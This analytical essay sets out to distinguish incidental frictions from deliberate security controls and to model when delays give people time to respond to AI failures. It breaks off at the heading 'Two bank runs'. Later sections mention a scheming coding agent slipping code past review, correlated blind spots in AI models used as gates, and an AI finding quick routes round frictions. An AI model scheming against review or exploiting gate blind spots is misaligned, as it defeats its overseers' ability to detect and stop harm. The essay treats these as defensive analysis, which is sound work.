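# Incidental frictions and deliberate security controls: which of them give people time to respond to AI failures?

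## What are the two kinds of friction, and how can they be told apart?

In debates about AI risk, friction means anything that makes an action slower, more expensive or less likely to succeed. A form that a clerk has to retype is friction, and so is a bank's refusal to pay somebody on a government blacklist. Many people expect a dangerous AI failure to unfold slowly, because an AI system that did large-scale harm, by intent or by blunder, would need money, materials, permissions and other people's work, which take time to get. How far that expectation holds depends on where the friction comes from. Some friction exists only because nobody has automated the step yet, and some exists because somebody decided that the step should take time or sometimes fail.

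An ordinary purchase contains both kinds of friction. Suppose a small firm wants a drum of a toxic chemical whose sale the law restricts. (Rules differ by country and substance, and the times here are invented.) The firm asks a supplier for a price, and a salesperson takes two days to reply. The supplier's accounts department sends a form, which the firm prints, signs and scans, and a clerk then types it into another system. That takes three days. The supplier's compliance officer, who can refuse the sale, asks for the firm's licence and compares it with the stated use. This takes three more days, although the officer spends only twenty minutes on the file. The firm's bank compares the parties to the payment with government lists of banned people and entities, which is called sanctions screening and takes seconds. The supplier makes a fresh batch, which needs a day to dry, and delivery by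 lorry takes another day. The drum arrives after ten working days.

The slow reply and the retyping are incidental friction, which nobody introduced for safety and which exists because a step is still manual, awkward or poorly connected. The licence check and the sanctions screening are deliberate controls, which someone imposes and maintains to prevent, limit or detect harm. The drying is a physical limit, a delay set by nature or matter that neither automation nor a rule can quickly remove. An observer who knows only the order and delivery dates sees ten days of delay, but better software at the supplier would affect the parts of that delay very differently.

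### The friction argument

The friction argument is that real-world frictions would slow a harmful AI enough for people to notice and stop it. Its supporters differ on the details, but its core has three premises.

1. Harmful action on a large scale needs many steps in the real world.
2. Those steps are slow.
3. People can notice what is happening and intervene in the meantime.

If all three premises hold, people get a response window, which begins when they detect the failure and ends when they can no longer prevent the harm. Each premise can fail separately. The first fails for harm that occurs entirely through software, such as the deletion of records. The third fails when nobody is watching or when the people watching don't understand what they see.

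Research on industrial accidents gives some reason to doubt the third premise. The sociologist Charles Perrow, quoted on the web page *Book Review*, wrote about failures in complex plants that were "not only unexpected, but are incomprehensible for some critical period of time". At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, four failures interacted, and the instruments gave the operators correct but misleading readings. The operators followed their training and made things worse. According to the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, the whole core would have melted without the insight of somebody who arrived about two hours into the accident. The operators had not been able to use those two hours. But even a little time can help a great deal when people understand what is happening. According to the same entry, 3,000 people died when the Vaiont dam in Italy failed without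 warning, while a few hours' warning before the Grand Teton dam failed in the United States kept the deaths to a few.

The second premise, that the steps are slow, depends on the difference between incidental and deliberate friction. It describes how offices, banks and suppliers work at the time it is stated, but the argument needs the steps to be slow on the day of the failure. That may be years later, after these organisations have spent years trying to get faster. The gap in time hardly matters for a physical limit. It matters for a deliberate control if the people who maintain it lose interest or lose the argument for keeping it. It matters most for incidental friction, which lasts only because nobody has got round to removing it. The premise may therefore stay true much longer for some steps than for others, and a person can accept it about laboratory work while doubting it about paperwork.

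### Perrow's two kinds of slack

Three older bodies of work make a similar distinction, for reasons unrelated to AI. The earliest is Perrow's normal accident theory, which he developed after Three Mile Island and published in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. The theory sorts systems by whether their parts interact in a simple line or in complex ways that designers cannot foresee, and by how tightly the parts are coupled. A notice of the book on the patient-safety website AHRQ PSNet describes coupling as tight when a process, once started, has to finish within a certain time.

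*Accidents, Normal* reprints Perrow's table of the characteristics of loosely and tightly coupled systems. In a loosely coupled system, people can delay steps, change their order or use another method, and they have some slack in supplies, equipment and staff. A tightly coupled system has a fixed sequence, only one workable method, no room for delay and little slack. A university is loosely coupled because somebody can stand in for an absent teacher, and a dean can postpone or reverse a mistaken decision. A dam is tightly coupled because the failure of one component makes others fail.

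The table contrasts the buffers and substitutes in loosely coupled systems, which are "fortuitously available", with the buffers in tightly coupled systems, which are "designed-in, deliberate". This is close to the distinction between incidental friction and deliberate controls. Perrow argues that when a process runs fast and in a fixed order, the only slack is what somebody put there beforehand. He does not rank accidental slack below designed slack, and in a university accidental slack works well.

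This seems to apply to automation too, although the table is a snapshot and doesn't describe change. When a firm automates a chain of steps, it moves from loose towards tight coupling, because each step follows the last without a pause, in an order that the software fixes, with fewer people nearby who could do something else. The fortuitous buffers disappear, and nothing replaces them unless somebody designs new ones. Systems can also become less tightly coupled. According to *Accidents, Normal*, this happened to some extent in air traffic control once separation rules and narrow lanes were technically feasible, and the slack between aircraft there comes from the rules.

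Fortuitous buffers have done a lot to limit the harm from past accidents. The Flixborough chemical plant in England exploded on a Saturday in 1974 and devastated part of the nearby town, but few workers were in the plant and most of the townspeople were out shopping. A cloud of explosive vapour formed over a Florida suburb at night, when no cars or lorries were around to ignite it. After the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, which killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, and a smaller accident in West Virginia, the US government counted 17 chemical releases in the United States over 20 years that had the catastrophic potential of Bhopal. Each time, the other conditions that made Bhopal so deadly were absent. This is reassuring because it suggests that a catastrophe needs many things to go wrong together, but plant managers cannot arrange for such lucky circumstances in the next accident.

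*Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity* (Perrow, 1999) advises designers to break complex, tightly coupled systems into units with monitored links between them, to accept the resulting inefficiency, and to include redundancies and other safety measures from the start. But designed buffers are not always good ones. Scott Sagan, who studied accidents and near misses in the US nuclear forces, argued that redundancies may do more harm than good, and one of the four failures at Three Mile Island was in a newly installed safety device. If we know that a control is deliberate, we know something about its origin and upkeep, but not yet whether it works.

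### Protection that nobody decided on

Perrow was interested in what saves a system from its own failures, and the legal scholar Harry Surden drew the same distinction when writing about misconduct. *Structural Rights in Privacy* (Surden, 2007) argues that law protects only part of what people think of as their privacy. Much of the rest depends on what Surden called structural constraints, physical or technological barriers that make some conduct harder. Some are explicit, such as a fence that a landowner builds to keep people out, or encryption that a programmer uses to keep people from reading a file. Others are latent. They are by-products of the state of the world, particularly of its technology, and they hold people back although nobody designed them to.

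His main example is court records, which are public and can contain social security numbers and financial details. When the records existed only on paper, anyone who wanted those details had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for one large file after another and read thousands of pages. A determined investigator could do this, but nobody could do it casually or for everyone in town. That protection disappeared when courts began to put searchable documents on public websites, even though no legislature had repealed anything.

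Surden also explains why such losses surprise people. As long as something limits the unwanted conduct, policymakers have little reason to ask what it is. He warns against reading the absence of a law as a decision to leave an interest unprotected, because often nobody made a decision. Likewise, if no rule stops an AI system from opening accounts with five hundred chemical suppliers in one afternoon, the reason may be only that opening an account used to take three days of forms.

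He describes the loss of a latent constraint as both a slow erosion and a sudden drop. Both can be true, because the effort an act requires and people's behaviour change at different rates. In his account, structural constraints tend to be binary, in that hardly anyone engages in the conduct while the constraint is in place, and nothing hinders them once it is gone. Out of idle curiosity, people won't spend a week on a search, or even a day, but everyone does it when it takes a second. A steady fall in effort may therefore leave conduct unchanged for years and then change it suddenly. If that is right, the fact that a friction has held so far is weak evidence that it will hold next year.

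Lawmakers can replace a lost constraint, but the replacement often works differently. Surden contrasts a speed limit, which drivers can break at the risk of a fine, with a rule in a car's computer that prevents the car from exceeding 100 miles an hour. Latent constraints are often closer to the computer's rule, so a law that replaces one may protect less. Publishers tried to replace a latent constraint with one of the same kind. Copying a book or a film was once laborious, which was an incidental friction. When photocopiers and the internet made copying easy, publishers added a deliberate control, digital rights management, which is software that limits copying.

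They had noticed the loss and had money at stake, which is not true of everyone who benefits from a friction. Restoring the old difficulty in full would not always be right either, because paper files obstructed historians as much as identity thieves. Surden's rule of thumb is to constrain only the conduct that people know to be harmful and to allow the new technology's other uses.

### Slowness as a design choice

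*Desirable Inefficiency* (Ohm and Frankle, 2018) takes Surden's analysis further by collecting cases in which engineers, who are trained to remove waste, added some. It defines a desirably inefficient system as one that spends more time, energy or space than a basic problem requires, in order to solve a related and harder problem as well. Success on the basic problem can be measured mechanically, while the harder problem involves human judgement or values, such as fairness.

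The stock exchange IEX is Ohm and Frankle's best-known case. A broker with a large order usually splits it among several exchanges. A high-frequency trader, who makes money from very small differences in speed, can see the first piece arrive at one exchange and use a faster line to reach the others before the remaining pieces do. The trader buys the shares there first and profits when the rest of the order pushes the price up. IEX sends every message to and from the exchange through 38 miles of coiled optical fibre, which delays it by 350 microseconds. By the time a fast trader learns of a deal on IEX, the other pieces of the order have reached the other exchanges, so IEX doesn't have to ban the tactic or catch anyone using it.

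A more familiar example is the iPhone's passcode lockout. Under the settings that Ohm and Frankle took from Apple's 2018 security guide, the first four wrong guesses bring no delay. The fifth brings a wait of one minute, the sixth five minutes, the seventh and eighth fifteen minutes each, and the ninth an hour. Nine wrong guesses therefore mean 96 minutes of waiting, and the owner can set the phone to erase itself after the tenth. A forgetful owner usually gets in before the delays get long, while a thief who must try thousands of codes never gets through them.

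Engineers can tune both delays. IEX could lengthen or shorten its cable, and Apple can rewrite its schedule. The right length can't be derived from theory, since it depends on the behavior of honest people and on how much annoyance they will accept. Ohm and Frankle consider this adjustability the method's great merit, and call it a policy dial, as opposed to a switch. They would like regulators to use it where technology has removed one of Surden's latent constraints. For example, a regulator could require public face-recognition services to wait some minutes before they answer. A stalker could then no longer identify a passing stranger, while someone sorting holiday photographs would hardly mind the wait. However, whoever can lengthen a delay can usually shorten it too.

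Perhaps the most useful part of Ohm and Frankle's account concerns people who try to get around the delay. Apple enforces the lockout in a dedicated chip, and if a thief restarts the phone during a wait, the timer starts over. IEX could have produced its delay far more cheaply with a line of code, but it used fiber-optic cable. Ohm and Frankle think it probably chose cable because cable is inflexible. The exchange cannot remove the delay with a software change, and an outsider can check the delay by tracing the cable or timing the messages.

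They also discuss captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs, and remark that the mental work involved is "for now" plentiful among humans and scarce among machines. Captchas combine both kinds of friction. The site's owner imposes the puzzle on purpose, so it is a deliberate control, but it works only because of an incidental gap in machines' abilities, which nobody maintains. If that gap closes, the puzzle will no longer protect the site, even if it stays on the page.

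### Four tests

Perrow writes about the slack that operators can draw on, Surden about what holds wrongdoers back, and Ohm and Frankle about what designers choose. Their categories only partly overlap, and together they suggest four questions to ask about any slow step.

The two kinds of friction differ in why they exist now, which may not be why they began. One test is to imagine that the step could happen instantly and at no cost, and ask whether anybody would still want it to take time or to refuse some people. The compliance officer would still want to read the licence, so that friction is deliberate, whereas the salesperson's two-day silence is incidental because nobody would want it back.

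One way to tell the two kinds of friction apart is to ask whether anyone is responsible for maintaining the friction. A deliberate control is part of somebody's job or budget. The difficulty of searching paper court files was incidental, because the courts maintained the files but no official had the task of keeping them hard to search.

Another way to tell them apart is to ask whether anyone would notice and object if the friction were removed. In 2016 the FBI sought a court order that would have let it guess the passcode of a dead gunman's iPhone without the delays the phone imposes between attempts, and Apple fought the request in public. By contrast, Surden observes that latent protections often reach public debate only after they have eroded. An objection marks a deliberate control when it is that removing the friction will lead to harm. People also protest for other reasons. Clerks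 may oppose new software because they fear for their jobs, and high-frequency traders opposed IEX's delay because it cost them money.

One test is whether the friction adapts when someone gets round it. Bitcoin, the digital currency, requires computers to solve a puzzle before they can add a block of transactions to the shared ledger. The system automatically adjusts the puzzle's difficulty so that a new block appears about every ten minutes on average, even as the computers get faster. A garden fence does not adapt when a neighbour buys a drone with a camera, although the gardener may respond.

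| Test | Paper court records | iPhone passcode delay |
|---|---|---|
| Why does it exist? | The files were on paper, and clerks fetched them by hand | Apple wants to stop thieves from guessing the code |
| Who maintains it? | Nobody | Apple, in software and in a dedicated chip |
| Would anyone notice and object? | Few people, and mostly too late | Yes; Apple fought the FBI's request |
| Does it adapt? | No | Yes; a restart resets the timer, and Apple can change the schedule |

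The four questions are not independent. A friction seldom adapts unless someone maintains it, and that person has to notice the workaround first. As the fence shows, a control can also be fully deliberate and still fail the fourth test. It is probably best to classify a step by the first question and use the other three to check whether that classification matches how the step works in practice.

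### Hard cases

A bank that closes on Friday evening delays a thief's transfer until Monday, and the account's owner may notice over the weekend that something is wrong. But the bank closes because its staff go home, and the fraud department is not responsible for the closing time. Customers are pleased when the bank introduces payments at all hours, and a thief who knows the hours can strike on Monday morning. All four answers point to incidental friction. A time lock on the bank's vault, which keeps the door shut overnight even for a manager with the right key, causes much the same delay, but its answers point to a deliberate control, so the length of a delay does not show which kind of friction it is. The answers also point to a deliberate control for circuit breakers, the rules by which stock exchanges halt trading after a steep fall.

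The case is less clear if the bank's staff have learnt to use the gap, say by running their fraud checks on the transfers that pile up over the weekend. The checks are deliberate, but they rely on a pause that the bank never chose, and the bank may not realise this until it removes the pause.

Something similar can happen with a manual review. Suppose a firm has a bookkeeper copy supplier invoices into its payment system by hand because the two systems aren't connected. Over the years she has caught several frauds, because she remembers the suppliers' bank details and notices when they change. If the finance director knows this and has refused to automate the work for that reason, the review has become a deliberate control. If only the bookkeeper knows, the review is still incidental, and a project team automating the work will specify software that reads amounts and dates but doesn't check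 for changed bank details. An incidental friction can thus become a deliberate control without any change in the work itself, when somebody with the power to remove it decides to keep it for the protection it gives. Writing the reason down helps, because the finance director may leave.

A deliberate control can also become an incidental friction. Suppose a laboratory requires two signatures for a certain reagent because of an accident thirty years ago. Everybody who remembers the accident has retired, and the second person now signs without looking. Nobody can say what the rule is for, nobody has adjusted it to the way the laboratory works today, and nobody would object on safety grounds if a new ordering system dropped it. The definition of a deliberate control says that someone imposes *and maintains* the friction, and nobody maintains this one. The rule may go on protecting people for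 a while, but for the purpose of predicting what will happen to it, it is now an incidental friction. Hardware controls, such as the cable IEX preferred to a line of code, can outlast the memory of their purpose, whereas a software control may vanish in an update. But once nobody understands the cable, it stays in place only through inertia, as incidental frictions do.

The last hard case is the most likely to mislead someone adding up delays. The compliance officer in the opening example took three days to complete a twenty-minute check because the file spent the rest of the time in a queue. The check is deliberate, since the officer reads the licence in order to refuse dangerous buyers, but the queue is incidental, since the supplier would gladly get rid of it. Labelling all three days a deliberate control would wrongly suggest that the delay will last as long as the check does. The IEX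 delay is itself the protection, whereas the licence check protects through the officer's power to refuse. A faster check may therefore protect just as well, or better if the officer is less rushed, but it would leave people less time to respond.

Of the ten days, the price took two, the forms three, the licence check three, and the drying and the journey one each. All but twenty minutes of the licence check was waiting. If good software removes every incidental delay and leaves every deliberate control as strict as before, the drum arrives after two days and about twenty minutes instead of ten days. The numbers are made up, and the proportions could be different in another trade, but the calculation shows how a statement such as "safety checks take three days" can be accurate now and still be a poor prediction of how long the checks will take in future.

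### Physical limits

The remaining delays in the example are mostly drying and driving. Surden would count some delays of this sort as latent constraints, since his category includes the physical state of the world as well as the technological, and he mentions mountains and rivers. That was reasonable for his purpose, but here it would group delays that a software update can remove with delays that no software can, such as the time cells take to divide or concrete takes to cure. The four tests work badly on these physical delays. Nobody maintains such delays or needs to, so the lack of a keeper means little for concrete, though it is an alarming sign in a paper-based office.

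To find the physical limit in a slow step, one can ask how much of the delay would remain if the people involved had all the staff, money and software they could use. Often less would remain than one would first expect. One of Surden's examples from 2007 was secretly sequencing another person's DNA to learn about their risk of disease, which the resources required put out of reach at the time. Surden called this constraint fragile because it depended on the state of the technology, which was changing rapidly. It was not a physical limit, even though the work involves chemistry and biological samples. The lorry's day is also only partly physical. The distance takes time to drive, but if the driver sets off only the next morning, the overnight wait is incidental.

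A physical limit also slows only a particular process, and there may be a faster way to reach the same goal. Nobody can make a slab of concrete cure in an hour, but a builder can buy one that cured last month. Ten slabs poured at the same time cure as fast as one, so the limit delays the first slab but does little to restrict how many are made. Anyone who relies on a physical limit for time to respond therefore has to show that there is no faster way to get the same result, which is harder to establish than the speed of the process itself.

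The most durable frictions may be those in which someone deliberately uses a physical limit. The stock exchange IEX placed 38 miles of fiber-optic cable between itself and its customers, and no trader can pay to make light travel faster through it. The delay has a stated purpose, IEX is responsible for it, and outsiders can measure it. Without such a decision, a physical limit may not be where it would slow the harm.

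## When does a friction give people time to respond?

A delay gives people time to respond only if it comes after they have noticed the problem and before the harm is beyond repair. Let T be the moment at which the harm becomes irreversible, d the moment at which somebody detects the failure, and r the time people then need to stop it. The response window is T − d, and the response succeeds if

T − d ≥ r.

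Suppose a bank can't recover a fraudulent transfer after five o'clock and needs an hour to freeze the money. If it notices the fraud at three, the window is two hours and the bank has an hour to spare. If it notices at half past four, it loses the money, even though the transfer takes just as long. Holding the transfer an hour longer, noticing the fraud an hour earlier or freezing the money an hour faster would each add an hour to the bank's margin. The formula also gives the latest useful detection time, T − r, which is four o'clock here.

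### Protection, detection and reaction

People who guard buildings have reasoned this way for decades. In *Intrusion Detection Misconception*, Betts (1990) advised security managers to work out their response time, identify the layers of defence around an asset, and compare the response time with the delay each layer would cause. Schwartau (1998) applied the idea to computers in *Time-based security explained*. He later restated his rule in a magazine article as P > D + R, meaning that a protection must hold for longer than it takes to detect an attack and react to it. If time is measured from the start of the attack, P, D and R correspond to T, d and r, so this is the same inequality except when the two sides are equal.

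In Schwartau's example, burglars break a jewellery shop's plate-glass window with one hammer blow, so P is zero. Sensors detect the break-in within a second, and the burglars expect the police to arrive two minutes later. The shop is therefore exposed for 121 seconds, and the owner has to ask how much the burglars can take in that time.

He recommended the same pessimism about networks. Nobody can say how many hours a firewall will keep an intruder out, so a cautious administrator sets P at zero and adds up the detection and response times. In his illustration, software detects an intruder in 10 seconds, the alert takes 2 minutes to reach somebody, and that person needs 5 minutes to get to a keyboard and 2 minutes to fix the problem. The intruder can act freely on the network for 9 minutes and 10 seconds. Supporters of the friction argument instead assume that P is large for harmful projects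 in the physical world. They therefore need to estimate P, and the estimate has to hold against somebody who is trying to reduce it.

Schwartau's exposure time is also useful when harm accumulates gradually, which a single T describes badly. A burglary, for example, does its harm minute by minute, and no one moment makes it irreversible. The loss is then roughly the rate of loss multiplied by d + r.

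### Why delay before detection doesn't count

Whitehead, Potter and O'Connor (2007), in *Nuclear Power Plant Security Assessment Technical Manual*, describe a saboteur who has to get through a fence, an outer door, a wall and an inner door to destroy a pump. Every barrier takes time, but they write that any delay before the guards know about the saboteur is "of no value" to the protection system, because it gives nobody additional time to respond. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also advises that only delay after the first detection helps.

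Whitehead and colleagues therefore look for the critical detection point, the last place on the route where the remaining delay still exceeds the guards' response time. They judge a plant by how likely the guards are to detect the saboteur by then, rather than by its total delay or the overall chance that a sensor goes off. As an invented example, suppose the fence takes one minute to get through, each door two, the wall five and the pump three, and the guards need nine minutes. When the saboteur starts on the wall, ten minutes remain, so an alarm then is just in time. At the inner door, only five minutes remain. Even an excellent sensor there would be too late to stop this saboteur, so the plant depends on somebody hearing the noise at the wall.

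Detection also requires somebody to look at the alarm and judge it genuine, and d is the time at which that happens. Sandia National Laboratories' *Critical Components of the Physical Protection System (PPS)* (2013), a set of training slides, has the slogan "An alarm without assessment is not detection." By this definition, detection at Three Mile Island came about two hours into the accident, when a newcomer made sense of the situation.

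Early delay can also deter people from trying. Whitehead and colleagues leave deterrence out of their calculations because they consider it nearly impossible to measure, and they warn that an absence of attacks does not prove it. Many of Surden's latent constraints, such as the hours spent in the records office, work by deterrence. Such friction reduces the number of attempts but doesn't give people more time to respond to those that go ahead. It may also deter less when a program does the work, because a program can search files all night at little cost.

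### A project with four steps

Suppose a harmful project has four steps, each of which has to wait for the one before: payment (3 days), procurement (10 days), physical work (30 days) and delivery (5 days). The harm becomes irreversible on delivery, on day 48. If somebody detects the project on day 20, the window for responding is 28 days. A response that takes 14 days finishes on day 34, two weeks before delivery.

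Now automation cuts the four steps to 0.1, 2, 12 and 2 days. The harm is done on day 16.1, although nobody has repealed a rule or switched off a safeguard. Detection on day 20 comes 3.9 days too late, so even an instant response would fail. A detection time of 20 days isn't pessimistic. *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) reports that discovery took 198 days on average in the 150 publicly reported computer breaches with exact figures.

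The authorities might add a control that silently delays the project by 3 days. This moves the harm to day 19.1, which is still before anybody knows. An alarm on day 2, without the delay, leaves 14.1 days to respond. The response then succeeds with about two and a half hours to spare, which is too small a margin to rely on. The alarm and the delay together give 17.1 days.

| Version of the project | Harm irreversible (T) | Detection (d) | Window (T − d) | Does a 14-day response succeed? |
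|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual steps | Day 48 | Day 20 | 28 days | Yes, 14 days to spare |
| Automated steps | Day 16.1 | Day 20 | None | No |
| Automated, silent 3-day hold | Day 19.1 | Day 20 | None | No |
| Automated, alarm on day 2 | Day 16.1 | Day 2 | 14.1 days | Yes, 0.1 days to spare |
| Automated, alarm and hold | Day 19.1 | Day 2 | 17.1 days | Yes, 3.1 days to spare |

The last row assumes that the hold comes after the alarm. Suppose the alarm goes off when a supplier receives an order on day 2. If the supplier then holds the order for three days, the window grows to 17.1 days. If the bank instead holds the payment for three days before the order goes out, the order, the alarm and the harm all come three days later, and the window stays at 14.1 days. The nuclear engineers' rule applies here too, so the same hold can add three days or none, depending on whether it comes after or before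 the alarm.

People might notice a faster project sooner than the fixed detection date assumes. In the manual version, day 20 falls 7 days into the 30 days of physical work. If people notice something that happens at that stage, such as a smell or a delivery of odd equipment, they would notice the automated project on day 4.9. They would then have 11.2 days to respond, which is still 2.8 days too few.

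The failure comes from the project speeding up more than the people watching for it and trying to stop it. If automation had divided T, d and r all by three, the response would still succeed, because dividing both sides of the inequality by three doesn't change whether it holds.

### The steps that set the finish date

The four steps run one after another, so a day saved in any of them brings the harm forward by a day. In most projects, some steps run at the same time. The finish date then depends on the longest chain in which each step must wait for the one before it, which project managers call the critical path. A delay outside that chain postpones the finish only if it is long enough to make another chain the longest.

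Suppose the courier in the example needs a background check that starts on day 0 and takes 20 days. In the manual project, the goods aren't ready until day 43, so the check causes no delay. In the automated project, the goods are ready on day 14.1 but wait until day 20 for the courier, which delays the harm from day 16.1 to day 22. The time a friction gives therefore depends on how fast the other steps are, and someone who studied only the manual project would have dismissed the check as irrelevant.

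Small delays can also combine. If a side branch of a project has five days of slack, a five-day delay to either of two successive tasks in it doesn't delay the project, but five-day delays to both delay it by five days. Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2026), in *The Project Scheduling Interdiction Problem with Delay Groups*, study delays with a common cause. In one of their examples, the Boeing 787, shortages of shared parts, especially fasteners, slowed many assembly tasks at once, and the slowdowns added up to years. Wu and colleagues conclude that planners who treat delays as independent can substantially underestimate the worst case.

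This suggests slowing a harmful project by putting a control on an input that many steps need. It also suggests that incidental friction can vanish quickly. If ten steps are slow because they all use one awkward ordering system, a better system speeds up all ten.

### The quickest way round

An attacker will respond to delays by changing the critical path. *On the Complexity of Delaying an Adversary's Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2005) models a contest between a project manager and an opponent who can delay some of the tasks, for instance through embargoes or military strikes. The opponent moves first, and the manager sees the delays before responding. The manager then finishes as early as possible by spending money to speed up other tasks or by switching to another technology. The model grew out of work on nuclear-weapons programmes, where the alternative technologies were different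 means of enriching uranium.

The opponent gains only the time between the original finish date and the earliest one still available. If one supplier holds orders for 30 days and another has no hold but takes four days longer to deliver, the hold adds only four days. Zheng and Albert (2019) similarly assume that, in attacks on computer infrastructure, each attacker looks for the route that finishes soonest. Whitehead and colleagues point out that a vault door that resists explosives for several minutes is a waste of money in a wall that hand tools can breach in seconds.

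The manager in Brown and colleagues' model knows exactly what the opponent has done, and few real attackers know that much. When an AI system blunders, nothing steers it towards the weakest point, so the typical level of friction matters more than the lowest. But an AI system whose operators reward it for finishing tasks quickly may find the quick routes even if it has no hostile purpose.

Whitehead and colleagues observe that a saboteur can rush without regard for alarms, or move stealthily however long it takes. Their calculations assume the worst combination for the defender, in which the saboteur moves stealthily up to the critical detection point and rushes from there. *Managing a Secret Project* (Pinker, Szmerekovsky and Tilson, 2013) analyses a manager who wants to keep an adversary "in the dark" for as long as possible. *On the complexity of project scheduling to minimize exposed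 time* (Pinker, Szmerekovsky and Tilson, 2014) minimises the time between the adversary's discovery of the project and its completion, which is the time the adversary has to respond. In a related game, *Timely exposure of a secret project* (Hermans, Hamers and colleagues, 2019) shows that the attacker can do no better than to start each activity as late as the schedule allows.

So a project can be slow overall and still leave defenders little time to respond. An attacker might spend six months on purchases that look innocent and then one week on work that is unmistakably malicious. Friction slows the attacker during those six months, but defenders have only the final week to respond to a clear threat.

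### Delays and caps

A deliberate control can delay an action, limit its size, refuse it or alert somebody, and many controls do several of these. A control that only delays the action makes T later and, as with the silent hold, achieves nothing unless detection comes in time.

How long a daily transfer cap delays an attacker depends on how many accounts the attacker has. If each account can send at most $10,000 a day, moving $1 million takes 100 days through one account but only one day through 100 accounts. The cap's effectiveness therefore depends on the identity checks that stop one person from opening 100 accounts. If those checks hold the attacker to five accounts, the transfer takes 20 days.

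Unlike a delay, a cap has some value even when detection comes late. Suppose again that people notice on day 20 and need 14 days to respond. The attacker can take at most $340,000 through a single capped account in those 34 days, because the cap limits the loss every day, including the days before anyone notices. A cap helps with harm that accumulates, such as theft, but much less with harm that needs only one small action.

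### Gates and alarms

A gate refuses actions, and if it were perfect, T would never come. Suppose a gate catches 90% of harmful attempts, each independently, and an attacker makes ten. The probability that it catches all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the probability that at least one gets through is about 65%. The gate is therefore a poor barrier against a persistent attacker. But the probability that it refuses none of the ten is one in ten billion, so it almost certainly raises an alert.

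The IAEA uses the same calculation for an intruder who passes several sensors. If the sensors work independently and sensor i detects the intruder with probability pᵢ, the probability that at least one of K sensors does so is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_K).

The IAEA counts only the sensors that are triggered early enough for the guards to respond, and the same restriction applies to the gate. If the successful attempt causes irreversible harm within the hour, the nine refusals in the log will help only with the later investigation. The alert is useful if the steps remaining after the gate take longer than the response.

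The number of attempts also matters. An attacker who tries once has a 10% chance of getting through, and if that attempt succeeds, there is no refusal or alert. More attempts make success more likely but secrecy much harder, so the attacker has to choose between them.

All of this changes if the gate's errors are correlated. At the extreme, all ten attempts share the feature the gate checks, so it catches all of them or none. The attacker then gets through only 10% of the time, but each success comes without a single refusal. The chance that all ten attempts pass rises from one in ten billion to one in ten, and an attacker who has found the blind spot can use it again. Correlation is plainly harmful when an attempt must pass several gates in a row. Three such gates let through one attempt in a thousand if their errors are independent, but one in ten if they share a blind spot.

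The assumption of independence is especially doubtful when the gates are AI models that check one another's work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested rough numerical estimates and found that 30 answers from different models were worth about 1.65 independent ones. None of these studies tested the screening of payments or chemical orders, where errors may overlap more or less. But a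 firm that adds a second model as a second gate should measure the overlap before it multiplies the probabilities.

An alarm makes d earlier only if somebody reads it. If nobody reads the refusals, the attacker at the 90% gate can keep trying without risk, and 44 attempts bring the chance of success to 99%. People stop reading alerts when nearly all of them are false. Whitehead and colleagues suggest pairing two different kinds of sensor, such as seismic and electric-field, so that the alarm sounds only when both react within a set interval. If each sensor gives one false alarm an hour at random and the interval is one minute, the pair gives a false alarm about once in 60 hours. But the pair also misses more intruders. If each sensor independently catches 90% of them, the pair catches 81%.

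### Checks that take no time

A control can stop causing delay and still refuse the same customers, as the compliance officer's licence check can. For example, software can compare a name with a sanctions list in milliseconds and still block the payment.

A gate's slowness makes no difference for the customers it refuses, but it does delay a dangerous customer whom the gate wrongly lets through. A fast gate, however, can raise an alarm sooner. In the automated project, a check that flags the payment on day 0.1 gives a window of 16 days, almost two days more than the alarm on day 2.

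*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) applies a gate to AI agents that write software. It considers the objection that detecting a scheming agent and taking it down both take time, and that the agent's code may reach a product meanwhile. It proposes that no code merge into anything important until the code has passed a review. People's reaction speed then no longer matters for code that the review catches. For problems that come to light only after a merge, the paper proposes tracing everything the agent has contributed since its last clean state, pulling it from every build and checking it again. Reaction speed still matters in those cases, and T − d has to be at least r.

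### Frictions also slow the defenders

In February 2014 the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight to Rome hijacked the aircraft and flew it to Geneva. Farhang and Grossklags use this case to introduce their model of Schwartau's rule. The co-pilot told ground control what he was doing, so detection was not a problem. The aircraft landed at 6:02 in the morning, and the Swiss Air Force could not send an escort because it did not operate before eight on weekdays, during lunch breaks or at weekends. These office hours were an incidental friction, like the bank's closing time, but they delayed the response.

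Slow approvals have the same effect. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) reports that an AI system can analyse a stretch of security logs in under a minute, but that human decisions and approvals typically take up most of the response to a coordinated attack. Faster analysis makes d a little earlier but leaves most of r unchanged. Suppose 5 of the 14 days in the worked example are spent waiting for approvals. Without them, r is 9 days, and the latest useful detection moves from day 2.1 to day 7.1. In the version where people noticed the automated project on day 4.9, the 11.2 days they had would then be enough.

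The response can be much faster when software can undo the damage. *AIR* (2026) describes a system that monitors an AI agent's actions, contains incidents and repairs the agent's working environment. Containment and repair typically took about as long as the agent's actions. This helps if the agent deletes a file, but not if a drum of chemicals has already left the warehouse.

Some frictions that slow defenders are also deliberate controls. A hospital may require two signatures before anyone shuts down its network, because a shutdown on a false alarm could hurt patients. Dropping the second signature would shorten r but make mistaken shutdowns more likely. Schwartau advised getting approval in advance. Management agrees that under a given condition the administrator will take a given action, then call management and the lawyers afterwards. The managers still make the decision, but they make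 it before an incident begins.

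## What happens to response time when automation removes an incidental friction?

Bank runs are a useful test of the inequality T − d ≥ r because banks and regulators record how much money left and when. In a run, depositors who fear for their bank withdraw their money, and T comes when the bank can no longer pay the remaining depositors. The time regulators need to find a buyer, guarantee the deposits or arrange a loan is r. The effort of withdrawing money was an incidental friction, and banks have removed most of it over several decades.

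### Two bank runs

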